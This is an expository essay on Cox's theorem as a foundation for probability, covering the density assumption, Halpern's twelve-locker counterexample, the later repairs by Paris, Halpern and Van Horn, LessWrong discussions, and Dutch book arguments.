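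S must fall from 1 to 0 as its input rises from 0 to 1, since evidence for A shouldn't also be evidence for its denial. S(S(x)) must also equal x, because denying A twice gives A again. Many functions meet both conditions, including 1 − x and (1 − x)/(1 + x).

Nested propositions narrow the field, as they did for "and". Throw a die, and let y be the w-value of "even" and x the w-value of "a two". The product rule gives "a two, given even" the value x/y. There are again two ways to work out the value of "even but not a two":

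- Start with "even", and then suppose that it isn't a two. This gives y × S(x/y).
- Start with "not a two", which has the value S(x), and then suppose that it isn't odd. "Odd" has the value S(y) and implies "not a two", so "odd, given not a two" has the value S(y)/S(x). The result is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

The two results must be equal:

y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

For a fair die on the ordinary scale, y is 1/2 and x is 1/6. If S(x) is 1 − x, the two calculations are 1/2 × 2/3 and 5/6 × 2/5, which both equal 1/3. If S(x) is (1 − x)/(1 + x), they equal 0.25 and about 0.26, so this S is inconsistent with the product rule.

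The only functions that survive are those of the form

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m),

where m is some positive number. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, derive this with calculus. They differentiate a version of the equation until one side depends on one variable only and the other side on a different variable only. Two such sides can be equal everywhere only if both equal the same constant, and integrating twice then gives the formula. Here too, Aczél reached the result without assuming derivatives.

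The formula rearranges to w(A | X)^m + w(not-A | X)^m = 1. If p is defined as w^m, it therefore satisfies the sum rule. It also still satisfies the product rule, which completes the proof. Van Horn finds m by taking the w-value at which a proposition and its denial are equally plausible, and choosing the power that turns this value into 1/2. For the reasoner who stores squares, w can be the stored number itself. That value is then 0.25, so m is 1/2.

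### The gap in the two-way calculation

The calculation with Maundeville's report establishes the associativity equation only for values that occur together along some chain of nested propositions, because its x, y and z were the plausibilities of actual propositions. But constructing the ruler requires the equation for all values between 0 and 1, because the construction repeatedly combines c with itself, whether or not any proposition has the resulting plausibilities.

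Suppose a reasoner thinks only about one throw of a fair six-sided die. Its plausibilities are the 13 fractions from 0 to 1 with a denominator of 6 or less. No chain of nested events has steps of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, because it would have to narrow twelve equally likely outcomes to six, then three, then one, and a die has only six. The reasoner's beliefs therefore leave open whether F(1/2, F(1/2, 1/3)) equals F(F(1/2, 1/2), 1/3). This causes no problem for this reasoner, because its plausibilities are already probabilities, but Halpern used the same freedom to construct his counterexample.

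Jaynes treats x, y and z in the associativity equation as independent variables, free to take any values, without justifying this. In the half of the proof about "not", he introduces an arbitrary proposition D and says that "by various choices of D we can achieve all values" from 0 to 1. That is true only if the robot has enough propositions to choose from. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) instead uses a separate lemma to extend associativity to a whole interval, and notes that the solutions of such equations may depend heavily on the range of values for which they hold.

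Cox was aware of the problem, and his 1946 paper explicitly assumes that F is associative for all values. Halpern had at first listed him among the writers who seemed unaware of it, but accepted the correction when Paul Snow pointed out the assumption. Halpern argued that the assumption makes the theorem, if anything, less attractive. If F is associative everywhere and smooth enough, it is multiplication up to a change of scale, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility. On this reading, Cox assumes much of what he seemed to derive. He also assumes that the equation for S holds for all values, and Halpern had found only Paris mentioning that assumption.

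Paris closes the gap with a condition on the reasoner's plausibilities. His theorem takes Cox's two axioms for granted and adds five conditions:

| Condition | What it means | What it does in the proof | Who finds it natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Par1 | Every plausibility is a number from 0 to 1 | Gives F and S a fixed range to work on | Halpern, if beliefs are comparable at all; any other finite interval would do |
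| Par2 | On any possible information, the impossible gets 0 and the certain gets 1 | Fixes the two ends of the scale | Halpern, with the same proviso |
| Par3 | The plausibility of not-A falls as that of A rises | Helps to show that S has no jumps | Halpern thinks it easy enough to justify; Van Horn asks only that it never rise |
| Par4 | F is continuous, and strictly increasing in each input when neither is 0 | Makes F multiplication in disguise, once F is associative | Halpern thinks it easy enough to justify; Van Horn reports some dissent about "strictly" |
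| Par5 | For any three values from 0 to 1, some chain of nested propositions has steps as close to them as one likes | Extends the equations for F and S to all values | Van Horn defends a close relative of it; Halpern finds it neither natural nor reasonable |

Par5 is the density requirement. Together with continuity, it extends the associativity equation to all values. If the two sides of the equation agree at points arbitrarily close to (x, y, z), and both sides are continuous, they must also agree at (x, y, z). The equations for S extend in a similar way. According to Halpern, Paris uses Par5 only for these extensions.

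### Is density a reasonable thing to ask?

Coin tosses can illustrate the density requirement, Par5. Ten tosses of a fair coin are enough to define an event with any probability that is a multiple of 1/1024. Thirty tosses, ten for each step, are therefore enough for a chain whose three steps come within a thousandth of any three chosen values. But Par5 must hold for every margin, however small, so no fixed number of tosses satisfies it, and neither does any finite set of propositions. It doesn't require a continuum of plausibilities, though, and the fractions would be enough because there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number.

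Halpern objects that many domains of interest to AI researchers are finite, so a version of the theorem that relies on Par5 doesn't apply to them. Par5 also rules out any notion of belief with a finite number of grades, such as a ten-step scale from "almost certainly false" to "almost certainly true". In the LessWrong thread, one reader thought continuity was easy to justify because a reasoner only needs to be able to toss a coin any number of times and remember the results. The reader became less sure after noticing that this requires unlimited memory.

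Van Horn's defence is that a logic of plausible reasoning should be universal. Ordinary logic applies to any subject about which people can state propositions, and mathematics would have made little progress if each new field had needed its own rules of inference. He argues that an extended logic should at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions, whatever their plausibilities. A theory that excludes whole intervals of plausibility values couldn't do that.

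Van Horn adds that a finite set of propositions can have infinitely many plausibilities, because plausibility also depends on information. Suppose someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle of a given width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side changes smoothly with the triangle's shape, so this one proposition can have infinitely many plausibilities. Van Horn says that they range from near impossibility to near certainty. That looks like a slip if all parts of the perimeter are equally likely, because in a very tall triangle the sloping side is almost as long as the vertical one, and the plausibility approaches 1/2. The example still supports his claim, and it would cover the whole range if the point were known to lie on one of the two shorter sides.

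Van Horn's defence suits Jaynes's project well, because someone designing a robot that may meet any problem has good reason to want rules that work for every combination of values. The defence is less persuasive as a criticism of a particular agent with a fixed stock of propositions and a limited range of possible information. Such an agent may never meet the cases that would determine its F, and we can't use the two-way calculation to show that it is inconsistent in cases it never meets.

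Differentiability is a convenience, since Aczél's longer proofs don't use it. Density can be dropped only if another strong assumption replaces it. One LessWrong critic complained that the theorem loses its philosophical force once such technical assumptions are spelled out. The complaint holds for density but not for differentiability.

### Why should "and" depend on only two inputs?

Everything so far assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on (A | X) and (B | A, X). Jaynes argues for this by describing how someone might decide whether "A and B" is true. First they decide whether A is true. If it is, they must also decide whether B is true, given A. If A is false, then "A and B" is false whether or not B is true. So someone who has the plausibilities for those two decisions would learn nothing more about "A and B" from the plausibility of B alone.

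For readers who aren't convinced, Jaynes adds an argument by elimination. Besides the two inputs he favours, he considers (B | X) and (A | B, X). There are eleven ways to choose two or more of these four. He reports that Myron Tribus, in a 1969 book, tested all eleven on extreme cases and found that only two never violate common sense: Jaynes's own pair, and the same pair with A and B swapped.

Some of the eliminations are easy to check. Jaynes's example of eye colours rules out an F that uses only the separate plausibilities of A and B. Suppose instead that F used only the plausibilities of A given B and of B given A. If A and B are the same proposition, both inputs are 1, so F would assign the same plausibility to "the sun will rise tomorrow" as to "this ticket will win the lottery".

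Other eliminations are much less secure. A reader in the LessWrong thread reported that Tribus left most of the cases as an exercise. Van Horn, who also counts single inputs and treats mirror images as one, starts with nine candidates and can rule out only five. The remaining four are Jaynes's pair, that pair with either of the other two plausibilities added, and the rule that uses all four plausibilities. Tribus had an argument against two of them, but it relied on the problems that arise when reasoning from contradictory information, and Van Horn replies that one can assign an arbitrary value in such cases. He concludes that there is no completely compelling reason to single out Jaynes's pair. He prefers it because it is the simplest and because, as far as he knows, nobody has objected to it.

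Podobnik and Živko got further two years later. They supposed that F also took the plausibility of A given B as a third input, then replaced B with "A and B". The first two inputs stay the same, and so does the conjunction, since "A and (A and B)" is equivalent to "A and B". But the third input becomes 1, because A is certain given "A and B". So F does not depend on the third input.

The same substitution rules out the plausibility of B as a third input, but only with Podobnik and Živko's extra assumption that F is strictly increasing in all its inputs. The substitution changes the third input from the plausibility of B to the plausibility of "A and B", which is usually lower, so the answer should fall too, but it again stays the same. Podobnik and Živko also use this assumption to eliminate the rule with four inputs. The assumption is harder to justify here than for Jaynes's pair, because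 the dispute is about whether the extra inputs matter.

Podobnik and Živko also assume from the start that the four plausibilities completely determine the plausibility of "A and B". In 2009 a critic on LessWrong attacked this assumption, which Jaynes makes too. The critic argued that the eleven cases are a tiny and arbitrary selection of the things on which the plausibility of "A and B" might depend, and asked why it shouldn't depend on the structure of the propositions themselves. The critic didn't dispute Jaynes's conclusion, but thought the argument inadequate and its presentation misleading.

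One defender replied that graduate textbooks routinely leave tedious case analysis to the reader, and that Jaynes's book, at 727 pages, is more complete than most. This is a fair answer to the complaint that Jaynes didn't print all eleven cases, but the critic was asking about possibilities outside those eleven. The defender's other reply was more relevant. Whether "A and B" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true, so perhaps the requirement that equivalent propositions get equal plausibilities would rule out any dependence on further structure. The defender offered this as a conjecture and acknowledged that Jaynes doesn't prove it.

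The conjecture is false. Suppose a reasoner stores ordinary probabilities, but squares any probability conditioned on information that implies rain. It always gives equivalent propositions equal numbers. The reasoner doesn't know whether it is raining, and gives rain a plausibility of 0.5. Given rain, the probability that the streets are slippery is 0.6, which it stores as 0.36. It stores 0.3 for "it is raining and the streets are slippery". It also gives 0.5 to a coin landing heads and, given heads, 0.36 to a spinner stopping on red. It stores 0.18 for "heads and red". The inputs are 0.5 and 0.36 in both cases, but the outputs are 0.3 and 0.18, so no single function F gives this reasoner's plausibility for every conjunction.

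The beliefs behind these numbers are ordinary probabilities in mixed units, so nothing is wrong with them, but the reasoner lacks a common scale on which 0.36 means the same thing whatever the information. Wanting such a scale is reasonable, and even Halpern, who strongly criticizes the density requirement, calls Cox's two axioms "very reasonable" for anyone who accepts real-valued belief. But the common scale is part of what the axiom about "and" assumes. Jaynes's eleven cases can't establish it, because every one of them already assumes that a single function works whatever the information.

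## Does Halpern's counterexample refute the theorem, and can it be repaired?

Halpern's counterexample is a reasoner who satisfies both of Cox's axioms but whose plausibilities cannot be rescaled into probabilities. It refutes several published versions of the theorem, but not Cox's own 1946 version, because Cox made an assumption that most people who cite him leave out. Several correct versions now exist, and they rely on different assumptions.

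### A reasoner with three grades of belief

A simpler example shows why the theorem needs more than the two axioms. Suppose a reasoner gives a grade of 1 to whatever its information implies, 0 to whatever it rules out, and 1/2 to everything else. Its rule for "not" is 1 − x, and its rule for "and" is to take the smaller of the two inputs. These rules always agree with its grades. For instance, if "A and B" is neither certain nor impossible, at least one input is 1/2 and neither is 0, so the smaller is 1/2.

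No rescaling can turn these grades into probabilities. For a die throw, the reasoner assigns 1/2 to "even", to "a two, given even" and to "a two". The product rule would again require the rescaled value of 1/2 to equal its own square, so it would have to be 0 or 1, but the reasoner already uses those values for the impossible and the certain.

Dubois and Prade published an example with the same two rules in 1990. Halpern explains that the usual versions of the theorem each exclude it by some technical assumption. Cox required F to be twice differentiable, and the smaller-of-two rule is not differentiable where its inputs are equal. Others required F to be strictly increasing. Aczél assumed a rule for "or", which would give the plausibility of "A or B" from those of A and B when the two can't both be true. The three-grade reasoner has no such rule. It gives "a two" and "a four" 1/2 each whether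 or not it knows that the die landed on one of them, but it gives "a two or a four" 1 if it knows this and 1/2 if it doesn't.

*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) uses Cox-style axioms that require only that F never decrease, so the smaller-of-two rule is allowed again. According to the paper, choosing multiplication and adding the sum rule gives probability, while choosing the smaller-of-two rule gives possibility theory, a rival system in which "A or B" gets the larger of the two values. The claim about possibility theory can't be right as it stands. "A or not-A" must get 1, so in possibility theory either A or not-A must get 1. But the paper's axiom about "not" gives 0 to the denial of anything that gets 1, so every proposition would be certainly true or certainly false. To get possibility theory, we have to drop Cox's axiom about "not" as well as strict increase.

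### Twelve lockers

Halpern wanted a counterexample that no smoothness requirement could exclude. His reasoner considers twelve possibilities, each with a weight. We can picture them as twelve lockers in four rows, with a parcel in one locker.

| Row | Left | Middle | Right | All multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 10¹⁸ |

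The reasoner almost always divides weights as an ordinary Bayesian would. If it knows that the parcel is in the left or middle locker of row 1, it gives the left one 3/5. But whenever its information rules out none of the three lockers in row 4, it gives the left one a weight of 3 − δ and the middle one a weight of 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. So if it knows only that the parcel is in row 4, it gives the left locker (3 − δ)/19. If it then learns that the right locker is empty, it returns to the original weights and gives the left locker 3/5, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would give it (3 − δ)/5.

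Each row fixes one value of F.

| Row | Left, given left or middle | Left or middle, given the row | Left, given the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In row 1, for example, F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11. (Halpern writes the inputs in the opposite order from Jaynes, but his F gives the same output either way round.) Now combine the same three numbers with the two possible groupings:

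F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19,

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

The answers differ, so no associative F fits this reasoner. There is also no one-to-one function g that turns the plausibilities into probabilities obeying the product rule. With such a g, rows 1 and 3 would make g(3/19) equal to g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19), and rows 2 and 4 would make g((3 − δ)/19) equal to the same product. Two different plausibilities would then have the same probability, so g wouldn't be one-to-one.

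Cox's two-way calculation doesn't lead the reasoner to a contradiction, because no chain of nested propositions about the lockers has all three of the steps 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Row 1 has steps of 5/11 and 3/5, and row 2 has steps of 11/19 and 5/11. The reasoner therefore never has to work out one plausibility from all three steps by both routes.

F has to take particular values only at the finitely many pairs of inputs that occur. Halpern spends most of his proof checking that these values never conflict and that they rise when the inputs rise. He then draws a smooth surface through the points. The resulting F is infinitely differentiable, and strictly increasing wherever neither input is 0. Given any one piece of information, the reasoner's plausibilities are ordinary probabilities, so the rule for "not" is 1 − x and the plausibilities of exclusive propositions add. They break the rules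 of probability only in how the plausibilities given one piece of information relate to those given another.

The reasoner's numbers are only slightly wrong. Halpern chooses δ small enough that the shift never reverses the order of two plausibilities, which with these weights means δ is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the reasoner used its numbers as betting prices, its price for a ticket on the left locker of row 4 would be slightly too low given its prices for two other tickets: one on "left or middle", and one on the left locker that is void unless the parcel is in one of those two lockers. A customer could make a certain profit by trading all three, as in Yudkowsky's argument for the product rule, but even if the tickets paid a trillion pounds, the profit would be less than a ten-thousandth of a penny. So the betting argument reveals a tiny fault that Cox's two axioms don't rule out.

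Halpern conjectured that every system satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that is isomorphic to probability. He didn't define "close" or prove the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, his counterexample gives critics of probability little support.

### Which theorem does the example refute?

The example first appeared at a conference in 1996. The journal version, *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 1999. The title also refers to a theorem by Terrence Fine about reasoners who only rank propositions by plausibility, without assigning numbers. The locker reasoner's ranking is a counterexample to that theorem too.

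Halpern lists the variants of Cox's theorem by Heckerman, by Aleliunas, and by Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz as false. So even the conditional conclusion that Horvitz and his colleagues drew from their seven properties is false when there are finitely many propositions. Halpern doesn't claim to have refuted Aczél, who assumed infinitely many values, but he found a similar gap in Aczél's proof and in an earlier one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Both men took an equation that holds for the values a reasoner actually has and used it for all values.

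Cox had done this openly. Snow, who had defended the theorem in a 1998 journal article, locates the passage in *Cox's Theorem* (1999), a message to a mailing list. It is on page 6 of Cox's 1946 paper, in the second column, just after the associativity equation. The locker reasoner isn't a counterexample to what Cox wrote in 1946, because no associative F fits it. Halpern called his mistake a "glaring inaccuracy" but said it affected neither his results nor their interpretation.

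He also told the list in May 1999 that he had written a note with several correct versions of the theorem, though Halpern found none of their assumptions particularly compelling. Three days later Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, declared the "false counterexample incident" over. Snow added that Cox no longer needed the assumption by 1978, because Cox was then explaining the rules of probability as relationships among variables and said plainly what range and density of values he had in mind.

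Snow was more worried about Cox's followers. He complained that they had turned the theorem into a law that everyone must represent belief by a single probability distribution, which Cox had not believed. In a message that Halpern quoted the next day, Van Horn answered that Cox's opinions hardly mattered and that the argument had to stand on its merits. That seems right. Snow showed that the example does not refute Cox's theorem, but anyone who wants to use the theorem against a rival system still has to defend the assumption that protects the theorem from the example.

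### Three repairs and their prices

The note that Halpern mentioned, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, proves several versions, all by adapting Paris's proof. The simplest repair follows Cox in requiring F to be associative for all inputs and the rule for "not" to satisfy its two equations for all inputs. The theorem then holds even for a single throw of a die, but the reasoner has to obey equations about numbers it never uses. The only justification Halpern can see is that the equations provably hold for some of the numbers it does use. He finds the longer equation for "not" especially hard to think of as natural. Cox avoided that equation in 1978 by assuming from the start that the rule for "not" is 1 − x, which makes the theorem less impressive because it was supposed to derive the sum rule.

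Another repair adds coin tosses. Suppose we can extend the reasoner's plausibilities to cover the tosses of any number of fair coins, and the extended system still satisfies Cox's axioms and Paris's conditions, including density. Then the extended system is isomorphic to probability, and so is the original system inside it. Leonard Savage used a similar device in his work on choice.

Suppose we give the locker reasoner a wheel with nineteen equal slots instead of coins, and it assigns the usual fractions to groups of slots. A group of eleven slots, five of those eleven, and three of those five form a chain with the missing steps 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. The reasoner can work out the plausibility of the three slots in two ways, so F(3/5, 5/19) must equal F(3/11, 11/19). But its beliefs about the lockers make one of these (3 − δ)/19 and the other 3/19. So it can't keep those beliefs, assign the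 usual fractions to the wheel, and use one rule for "and" throughout.

A single wheel excludes this example, but someone could construct another with fractions that the wheel lacks, so the general theorem needs density. Halpern objects that the repair makes us extend a reasoner's beliefs to events nobody wanted to consider, and assume that the extension will obey all the requirements.

The remaining repair leaves each problem unchanged but applies one system to many problems. A plausibility of 3/5 must mean the same strength of belief whether it concerns lockers or wheels, and the same F and S must work for every problem. Density then has to hold only across the whole collection, so that for any three values some problem contains a chain with steps close to them. Each problem can be finite, but there must be infinitely many problems. In his original paper, Halpern called this perhaps the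 most reasonable way to recover Cox's result. He thought Jaynes had assumed something like it, since Jaynes worked with finite sets and treated infinite ones as limits.

This repair seems best suited to arguments about ideal reasoners, since it would be strange to call a reasoner ideal if its rules failed when a problem involved a wheel. But adding coins or considering a collection of problems doesn't help if the reasoner has only ten degrees of belief or finds some propositions incomparable.

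Halpern also reports Nir Friedman's conjecture that, for a single finite problem, the theorem holds if essentially all the reasoner's plausibilities differ from each other. Halpern thought this condition too restrictive even if the conjecture is true, because it would exclude a fair die.

### The argument on LessWrong

In 2021 a LessWrong user asked whether Halpern's paper undermined Jaynes's view of probability as extended logic. One contributor replied that the loophole exists only when a problem contains very few bits of randomness, meaning few independent uncertain details. As the number of bits grows, the irregularities in a rule for "and" that exploits the loophole must fit into smaller and smaller gaps between the values that occur. The contributor compared this to measuring a curve at evenly spaced points. The curve could take any value between two points, but if we assume a limit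 on how fast it changes, we can work out roughly where it is from the measurements.

The comparison is a good one, though the reply needs a stronger smoothness condition than Cox assumed. Halpern's F is infinitely differentiable, but that doesn't limit how steep it can be. Suppose that changing one input by some amount never changes the output by more than that amount, as is true of multiplication, and that the reasoner treats coins in the ordinary way. Then for any three values, thirty tosses provide a chain whose steps are within 0.001 of them. The two sides of the associativity equation are equal for that chain. Moving to the chosen values changes each side by at most 0.003, so the two sides differ there by at most 0.006.

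That makes the rule nearly associative. Someone would still have to prove that a nearly associative rule must be nearly multiplication on some scale, and that a similar result holds for the "not" rule. The contributor expected this to work but hadn't worked through the details. The reply is plausible and fits Halpern's own conjecture about closeness, but it weakens the original claim that every reasonable system is equivalent to probability. The new claim covers only reasonable systems with enough to reason about, and says they are approximately equivalent to probability.

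The contributor also argued from experience that Jaynes's methods give sensible results even on very small data sets. The questioner wasn't satisfied and asked how anyone could check this without an instrument for measuring plausibility. One can at least score forecasts against what happens. A good score would be evidence that the method is useful, but it wouldn't show that every alternative breaks a requirement of reason, which is the claim people cite Cox to support.

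The same user then posted *Is LessWrong dead without Cox's theorem*, which said that the forum talked a great deal about Jaynes and Cox but hardly at all about repairs. A question about whether Van Horn had fixed the theorem had gone unanswered. One reply to the new post held that the forum's method of rationality doesn't need any particular theorem to be true. Another participant called the problems purely technical and thought that most Bayesians on LessWrong had not become Bayesians because of Cox, much as most Christians don't believe because of the ontological argument. If so, the counterexample threatens few people's opinions, because the theorem was not the reason for them. Calling the theorem the foundation of Bayesian reasoning would then overstate its role.

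### Van Horn's theorem of 2017

Van Horn took a different route in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*. He asks how to extend ordinary logic, in which a premise either settles a question or doesn't, to a logic with degrees. A plausibility depends on two formulas only, the premise X and the query A. He makes four requirements:

- Logically equivalent premises give equal plausibilities, and so do queries that are equivalent given the premise.
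- Defining a new symbol, as mathematicians do when they abbreviate a long expression, doesn't change the plausibility of anything that doesn't mention it.
- Adding a premise about an unrelated subject changes nothing.
- If the premise makes A imply B but doesn't make B imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

None of these requires plausibilities to be numbers. Van Horn also doesn't assume that any two plausibilities can be compared, that they are dense, or that functions like F and S exist. The first three requirements are about what leaves a plausibility unchanged, and logical consequence already has the corresponding properties.

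A small example shows how the proof works. The premise is "if it is raining, the streets are slippery", and the question is how plausible it is that the streets are slippery. "Raining" and "slippery" can be true or false in four combinations. The premise rules out rain without slippery streets, and the streets are slippery in two of the remaining three combinations.

We now introduce a new symbol for each of the three remaining cases. By the requirement about definitions, this doesn't change any plausibility. The query is equivalent to "case 1 or case 2". We can also reverse the definitions, so that "raining" and "slippery" become abbreviations for statements about the cases, and then drop them. This leaves the plausibility of "case 1 or case 2" given that exactly one of three cases is true. Every question with two favourable cases out of three reduces to this one, whatever its subject, so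 the plausibility can depend only on the number of favourable cases and the total number of cases.

The requirement about unrelated premises means that only the ratio of the counts matters. If two of three cases are favourable and we add the premise that exactly one of five unrelated symbols is true, there are now fifteen cases, ten of them favourable, so two out of three is as plausible as ten out of fifteen. In the same way, three out of five is as plausible as nine out of fifteen. In a list of fifteen cases, "one of the first nine" implies "one of the first ten" but not the other way round, so by the last requirement three out of five is less plausible than two out of three. The same argument shows that any two plausibilities are comparable, so comparability is derived here rather than assumed.

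The last requirement is essential because the three-grade reasoner satisfies the other three requirements but gives 1/2 to both "one of the first nine" and "one of the first ten". Van Horn uses this reasoner to show why he needs the requirement.

His conclusion is that plausibilities match the fractions from 0 to 1, in the same order, and that the probability of A given X is

(number of truth assignments that satisfy both A and X) / (number that satisfy X),

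where a truth assignment is one way of making the basic propositions true or false. In the example, "slippery" gets 2/3. Of the two cases with slippery streets, one has rain, so "raining, given slippery" gets 1/2. The product is 1/3, which is the share of cases that have both.

### The price of getting the numbers too

In Van Horn's theorem, the premise also determines the starting probabilities, which Cox's theorem leaves open. With no premise, "it is raining" has probability 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered such a system and rejected it because it could never learn from experience. If each draw from an urn is a separate proposition, black or not black, then after a hundred black balls the probability that the next is black is still 1/2.

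Van Horn replies that Carnap left information out of the premise. Suppose we know that an urn contains either three black balls and one white, or one black and three white, and that someone will draw a ball, put it back and draw again. There are two possible urns and four possible balls for each draw, which makes 32 cases. The first ball is black in 16 of them, and both are black in 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. So the probability that the second ball is black is 1/2 before the first draw, and 10/16, or 5/8, once the first ball turns out to be black. Uneven probabilities can arise in the same way, when one coarse possibility contains a larger number of detailed cases than another.

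The premise has to be complete, though, as Bertrand's box paradox shows. One box has two gold coins in separate drawers, one has two silver coins, and one has a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the middle box and find gold. If you count only the possible contents of that box, there are two cases, gold-gold and gold-silver, so the probability that the other coin is gold seems to be 1/2. If you count the possible contents of all three boxes, there are six cases, and the other coin is gold in four of them, so the correct answer is 2/3. Even information that looks irrelevant can therefore change the answer, and two people who disagree about a starting probability may still disagree about what belongs in the premise.

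A reasoner can obey every law of probability and still violate Van Horn's requirement about definitions. For example, a Bayesian might give rain a probability of 0.9 and heads 0.5, and treat them as independent. If this person learns that it is raining if and only if the coin landed heads, the probability of heads rises to 0.9. Van Horn's requirement forbids that change if "rain" is a new symbol and the sentence its definition. The Bayesian can fairly object that "rain" already had a meaning and that the sentence gave new information. In Van Horn's logic, symbols have no meaning until the premise supplies one, so he would ask for the premise to include the evidence behind the 0.9. He leaves open whether people can always put their background information in that form.

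Van Horn argues that Halpern's example presumes a different plausibility function for each problem, whereas logic has one consequence relation for every subject. He compares the plausibility function to a computer program that receives only two formulas. His view is close to Halpern's repair, which uses one rule for many problems. The two agree, in effect, that a system meant for every problem must be probability, but they disagree about whether a system for one problem has to be part of such a system. Van Horn's theorem covers finite problems directly and treats infinite ones as limits, and he describes the work on infinite problems as unfinished.

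### Other sets of axioms

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, avoid assuming continuity and differentiability by extending plausibility from propositions to unknown quantities. They give each unknown a "plausible value", which works roughly like an expected value, and this combines Cox's approach with de Finetti's. They then derive the product and sum rules from five axioms, in what they call a "trivial proof". When a proof is that easy, the axioms usually contain most of the conclusion, so a sceptic about Cox's rule for "and" will want to examine the axioms about plausible values closely.

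Terenin and Draper (2015) were not fully satisfied with any of the earlier repairs. They offered another axiomatisation, which also extends the sum rule to infinite lists of exclusive propositions.

*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) objects that Cox's axioms tell us only how to calculate one probability from another. It defines the probability of A as the evidence for A divided by the evidence for "A or not-A", and assumes that propositions have equal probabilities when no evidence favours one over another. It arrives at the classical definition of probability, favourable cases divided by possible cases. Van Horn reaches the same definition, but he derives the equality of the cases from his requirements about definitions and equivalence instead of assuming it.

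### Which versions can the popular claim cite?

Paris's theorem, Halpern's three repairs and Van Horn's theorem are all correct. Anyone who says that a reasonable system of belief must be equivalent to probability can cite any of them, provided they also accept the assumptions of the one they cite.

| Version | What it adds to or puts in place of Cox's axioms | Does it cover a single finite problem? | What a critic can refuse |
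|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Density | No | Infinitely many propositions |
| Halpern, equations everywhere | F and S obey their equations for all values | Yes | Rules about values that never occur |
| Halpern, extra coins | Density after adding coin tosses | Yes, if the extension exists | Beliefs about irrelevant events |
| Halpern, many problems | One scale and one set of rules for all problems, with density across them | Yes, as one of many | A single system for everything |
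| Van Horn, 2017 | Four requirements drawn from logic | Yes | All information as formulas, and starting probabilities fixed by them |

The short version that people usually quote is not on the list. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, from July 2026, gives Cox's assumptions as real-valued degrees of belief, agreement with classical logic at the extremes, and identical results from equivalent lines of inference. The locker reasoner meets all three. Its plausibilities are real numbers, it gives 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, and it never gets two answers to a question about the lockers. The paper also mentions that a statement's plausibility must be related to that of its negation, and the locker reasoner meets this condition too. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, from April 2026, says that the result follows from requiring plausibility judgements to avoid contradiction,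 order dependence and incoherence. The locker reasoner never contradicts itself, and its plausibilities depend on what it knows, not on the order in which it learned it. The reasoner is therefore a counterexample to this version too, unless "incoherence" already includes breaking the product rule.

Adding one sentence would repair both statements: the same rules must work for every problem the reasoner might face, and those problems must be varied enough to bring the plausibilities close to any combination of values. This version also best supports Yudkowsky's remark that anything not Bayesian must fail one of the coherency tests. But density is then one of the tests, and a reasoner can fail it just by having ten grades of belief.

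## Is a reasoner who breaks one of Cox's requirements making a mistake?

Correct versions of Cox's theorem imply that a reasoner whose degrees of belief can't be rescaled into probabilities breaks at least one of the requirements. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the theorem treats it, along with the Dutch book argument, as an argument for probability as a normative theory, meaning a theory of how one ought to reason. That conclusion needs the further premise that one ought to meet the requirements, which the theorem doesn't contain.

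A single premise is unlikely to establish that breaking each of Cox's requirements is a mistake. A reasoner who finds "A and not-A" highly plausible is making a mistake by almost anyone's standards. A reasoner with only ten grades of belief fails the density requirement, but grading beliefs this coarsely does not seem irrational.

### Borrowing a penalty from Dutch books

People often fill the gap by pointing to what happens when violators bet, as Yudkowsky does in *Beautiful Probability*. This argument relies on a different theorem with its own assumptions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states it for an agent who treats credences as prices, so an agent with credence 0.4 in A will buy or sell a $1 ticket on A for 40 cents. If such an agent's credences break the probability axioms, someone can make a Dutch book against it. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that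 the agent has credence 0.4 in each but only 0.7 in "A or B". It buys the tickets on A and B for a total of 80 cents, sells one on "A or B" for 70 cents, and loses 10 cents whatever happens.

The textbook calls the assumption about prices "indefensible". One problem is that a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone. In one game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each ending adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, and an agent who priced tickets by average payoff would give everything it owned to play. A bet can also change what it is about. Someone almost certain to make no bets today still shouldn't pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they make none, because buying the ticket is itself a bet.

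In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg raises a problem about combining bets. The Dutch book works only if accepting each of the three trades separately commits the agent to accepting them together. But treating the tickets on A and B as jointly worth 80 cents comes very close to assuming that credences in exclusive propositions are additive, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repairs the argument by imagining a counterpart who shares the agent's beliefs, wants only money, and always maximises expected utility. If this counterpart accepts bets that together guarantee a loss, and nothing is wrong with its desires or its way of choosing, the fault must lie in its beliefs. This is a better argument than warning that a swindler might exploit the agent. However, one of its premises is that maximising expected utility is the right way to get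 from beliefs and desires to choices, so it can't also independently support expected utility.

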